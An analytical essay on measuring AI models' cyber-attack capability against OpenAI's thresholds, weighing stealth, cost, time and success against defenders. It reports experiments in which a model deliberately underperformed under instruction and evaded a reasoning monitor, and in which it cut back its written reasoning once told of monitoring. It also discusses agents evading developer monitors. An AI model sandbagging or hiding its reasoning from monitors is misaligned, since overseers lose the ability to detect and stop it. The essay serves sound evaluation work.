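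An agent might be inefficient on purpose. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its written reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of the deliberate errors. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch hidden underperformance. Astra did this only under instruction, and nothing suggests that it held back in its cyber tests. But if evaluators rated inefficient models as safer, a deceptive model could easily pass by being inefficient.

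Waste does provide some evidence, and a calculation shows how little it might be. An evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model is dangerous. If 60 per cent of dangerous models take wasteful routes and 80 per cent of harmless ones do, seeing a wasteful route lowers that chance from 50 to 43 per cent. If a dangerous model would complete the range 60 per cent of the time and a harmless one 5 per cent, seeing a success raises it from 50 to 92 per cent. (These figures are invented too, and waste would count for more if dangerous models were rarely wasteful.)

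The success has to be genuine, though. Astra's recall of a published flaw, for example, is weak evidence that it can find new ones. Even a genuine success supports conclusions only about similar targets.

Ruling out danger requires many failed runs. If an agent fails in all ten of its runs against defenders, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The defended networks in the example would then contribute up to 0.52 to the sum instead of zero. Bringing that upper limit below 5 per cent would take 59 runs, all of them failures. Those runs would cost about $9,900 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy. If they also lasted as long as its median run there, defenders would have to keep watch for more than 900 hours, and their time would probably cost far more than the tokens. The result would still apply only to those defenders and to the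 instructions and software the agent had used.

A developer can act before it has that much evidence. OpenAI tightened security around Astra when it could not yet rule out Critical, 25 days before it confirmed the verdict. That approach makes sense when a premature verdict causes some delay but a late one could allow severe harm.

### What a test without defenders overstates

Someone can accept this asymmetry and still object that evaluators overstate the danger when they ignore detection. AISI and the NCSC both provide evidence for this objection. AISI warned in April that results from ranges without defenders could not establish how a model would perform against a well-defended system.

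AISI repeated the warning after Zero Energy. Mathur quotes its statement that an attacker would also have to get into the network and "avoid or outpace" anyone monitoring it. An agent can therefore beat defenders by going unnoticed or by acting faster than they do, but Zero Energy measured only how long the attack took. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC also told readers not to treat the results as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today.

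The objection is strongest for the harms that OpenAI's framework is meant to prevent, such as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If robbing an unwatched company did $1 million of damage, an attacker would have to rob 200,000 of them to cause $200 billion. OpenAI assesses three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, the disruption of industrial controls or other critical infrastructure, and a major intrusion into international financial systems. Large financial institutions usually have security teams. If only the defended networks in the earlier example could lead to harm on this scale, the quiet agent would be ten times as dangerous as the noisy one, instead of 2.4 times.

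The objection is weaker in the other two scenarios. An exploit that spreads by itself may do its damage before most victims can respond, even if it is noisy. Operators of critical infrastructure do not always notice intruders, as CISA's red team found when it spent three months inside one operator's network.

OpenAI's statements can support either side. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that in December 2025, when OpenAI expected its next models to reach High, it said longer autonomous operation was making brute-force attacks possible. GRC Report's *OpenAI Flags Rising Cyber Threat as Next-Generation Models Advance* adds that, according to OpenAI, such attempts remain detectable in defended environments. Brute force is a very inefficient way to attack, and it may fail against a monitored target. But it may work where nobody is monitoring,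 and even a detectable attack can succeed if nobody responds in time.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* gives another reason to think cyber misuse is less dangerous than it looks. It argues that small-scale misuse will probably happen first and be noticed, and that a company that keeps a model on its own servers can then withdraw it. On this view, the noise an intrusion makes helps the developer as well as the victim. The argument doesn't apply to open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw.

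Noise and delay matter most when the network under attack belongs to the developer. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour in its research systems. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. If this works as planned, a model acting without permission has about an hour between first looking suspicious and being paused. A 15-hour route would then be a handicap, and a developer assessing the danger inside its own network would have good reason to measure how early the agent becomes detectable.

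An overstated verdict also does harm, because strict safeguards hinder defenders. In a test of defensive work that required a demonstration exploit, Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests with its ordinary safeguards and 92 per cent with the access that OpenAI grants to approved defenders. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI rated High, completed only 5 per cent with its ordinary safeguards, so on this measure most of the hindrance to defenders came before the Critical rating.

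Evaluators can address the objection by reporting one finding for hardened targets and another for defended targets. AISI's Zero Energy results would count towards the first but would not settle the second. A developer could apply OpenAI's current wording to the finding on hardened targets and use the finding on defended targets to estimate the remaining risk.

### What each measurement can decide

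In the table below, a decisive measurement can settle whether a model meets the threshold, if the test is sound. A supporting one can change the verdict in a borderline case. A diagnostic one helps explain a result but should not change the verdict.

| Measurement | OpenAI High | OpenAI Critical: exploits | OpenAI Critical: whole attacks | Wordings based on stealth or expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
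| Success rate on hardened targets | Decisive | Decisive | Decisive | Supporting |
| Cost per success | Decisive | Supporting | Supporting | Supporting |
| Time to goal | Supporting | Diagnostic | Supporting | Supporting |
| Route-length ratio | Diagnostic | Diagnostic | Diagnostic | Diagnostic |
| Share of wasted actions | Diagnostic | Diagnostic | Diagnostic | Diagnostic |
| Alerts by stage | Diagnostic | Not applicable | Diagnostic | Supporting |
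| Success against active responders | Supporting | Not applicable | Supporting | Decisive |

OpenAI's High and Critical levels differ in how often a model must succeed. To reach High, it has to automate operations well enough to remove a bottleneck, so it must succeed fairly often. To reach Critical, it only has to be able to do certain things, so a few genuine successes could be enough. But the condition about exploits refers to "many" systems, so successes on ten different systems would be better evidence than a hundred on one. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs show that it is reliable on Zero Energy but are little evidence of how it would do on other networks.

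Cost per success can be decisive for High because a model that needed $10 million for each break-in would not help anyone scale up. But an agent that cost somewhat more than a skilled person could still remove a bottleneck, because skilled attackers are scarce and a criminal can't hire a thousand of them at short notice. For Critical, a high price would limit who could use the model without changing what it can do. OpenAI accounts for this by including well-resourced attackers as well as smaller operations in its threat model, and by considering whether Astra reduces the expertise, time, cost or effort they need.

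Time to goal matters when an agent has to finish before somebody stops it. It matters much less when the agent is developing an exploit on the attacker's own machine, because an exploit that takes 290 hours gives the attacker the same ability as one that takes 29, unless the software's maker fixes the flaw first.

The route-length ratio is the least useful number for a verdict, because a more skilful agent might find a shorter route, which would make every earlier agent look worse. The share of wasted actions doesn't have that problem, but it relies on an evaluator's judgement.

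Measurements of an agent's path can still be useful after it fails. An agent that spent most of its budget on dead ends might succeed with more money or a better way of keeping notes. An agent that went straight to the right machine but couldn't exploit the flaw probably lacks the skill. An evaluator should therefore rerun the wasteful agent with a larger budget and better software before concluding that the model is safely below the threshold.

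Evaluators should individually list actions that reach outside the test network, because a route-length ratio would count them only as detours. OpenAI's threat model includes an AI model attacking a live outside target without permission. Evaluators should treat such actions as evidence about the model's alignment, meaning whether it acts as its developer and users intend.

Recording alerts by stage means noting which part of the attack set off each alert and how long the agent still needed to reach its goal. An evaluator can then use the same runs to estimate whether defenders with different response times would have stopped the agent. This measurement is only supporting evidence, because alerts depend on the detection product and an agent might change its plan if real defenders intervened.

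Success against active responders is decisive if a threshold covers hard-to-detect intrusions. It is also decisive for estimating expected harm if most of that harm would come from defended targets. Under OpenAI's wording, success against good responders would strengthen the case for Critical, but failure would not refute it, because a target can be hardened without having active defenders. If OpenAI wants detection to count, it should say so in its planned revision of the framework. The new wording would have to specify the defenders and their response time, since "defended" alone would be as vague as "hardened" is now.

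### Side effects of publishing a stealth score

A public score for stealth would help evaluators compare models, but anyone building an attack agent could also use it to make the agent stealthier. If the tasks and marking rules were published too, as they often are for benchmarks, a developer could run an agent repeatedly, see which actions lost points and train the agent to avoid them. A score based on real alerts would be more useful to both defenders and attackers than one based on a language model's opinion.

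Models can adapt to monitoring even without such training. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. When Astra had no information about monitoring, a monitor that read only its written reasoning caught every successful attack. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor, without asking Astra to evade it, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor missed far more attacks. A second monitor, which also had access to Astra's actions, still caught every successful attack. The same could happen in a stealth test if the instructions mention that somebody is counting alerts. The test would then measure how quiet the agent can be when warned, which may differ from how it normally behaves.

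An agent trained to avoid a company's security team may also become better at avoiding its developer's monitors, which are meant to stop it from acting without permission. This risk is a stronger reason for caution than the help a stealth score would give to criminals, who can already buy common security products and test their agents against them. Developers that measure stealth should not train agents on the results.

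A stealth score should be able to raise a model's threat rating but not lower it. If a noisy model received a lower rating than a quiet one with the same success rate, its developer could release it with weaker safeguards, and users could then make it stealthier themselves. The developer would also have a commercial reason not to look hard for instructions that made the model quieter.

Keeping all the results secret would deprive defenders of useful information, such as which stages of an attack their products miss. A reasonable compromise is to publish how many runs the defenders stopped and how quickly they responded, but share the alert records and marking rules only with security product makers and vetted security teams. OpenAI already does something similar by publishing a summary of its safeguards report without the details that could help attackers. It has also withheld the names of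 the browser and operating system that Astra broke into, while their makers work on the flaws.
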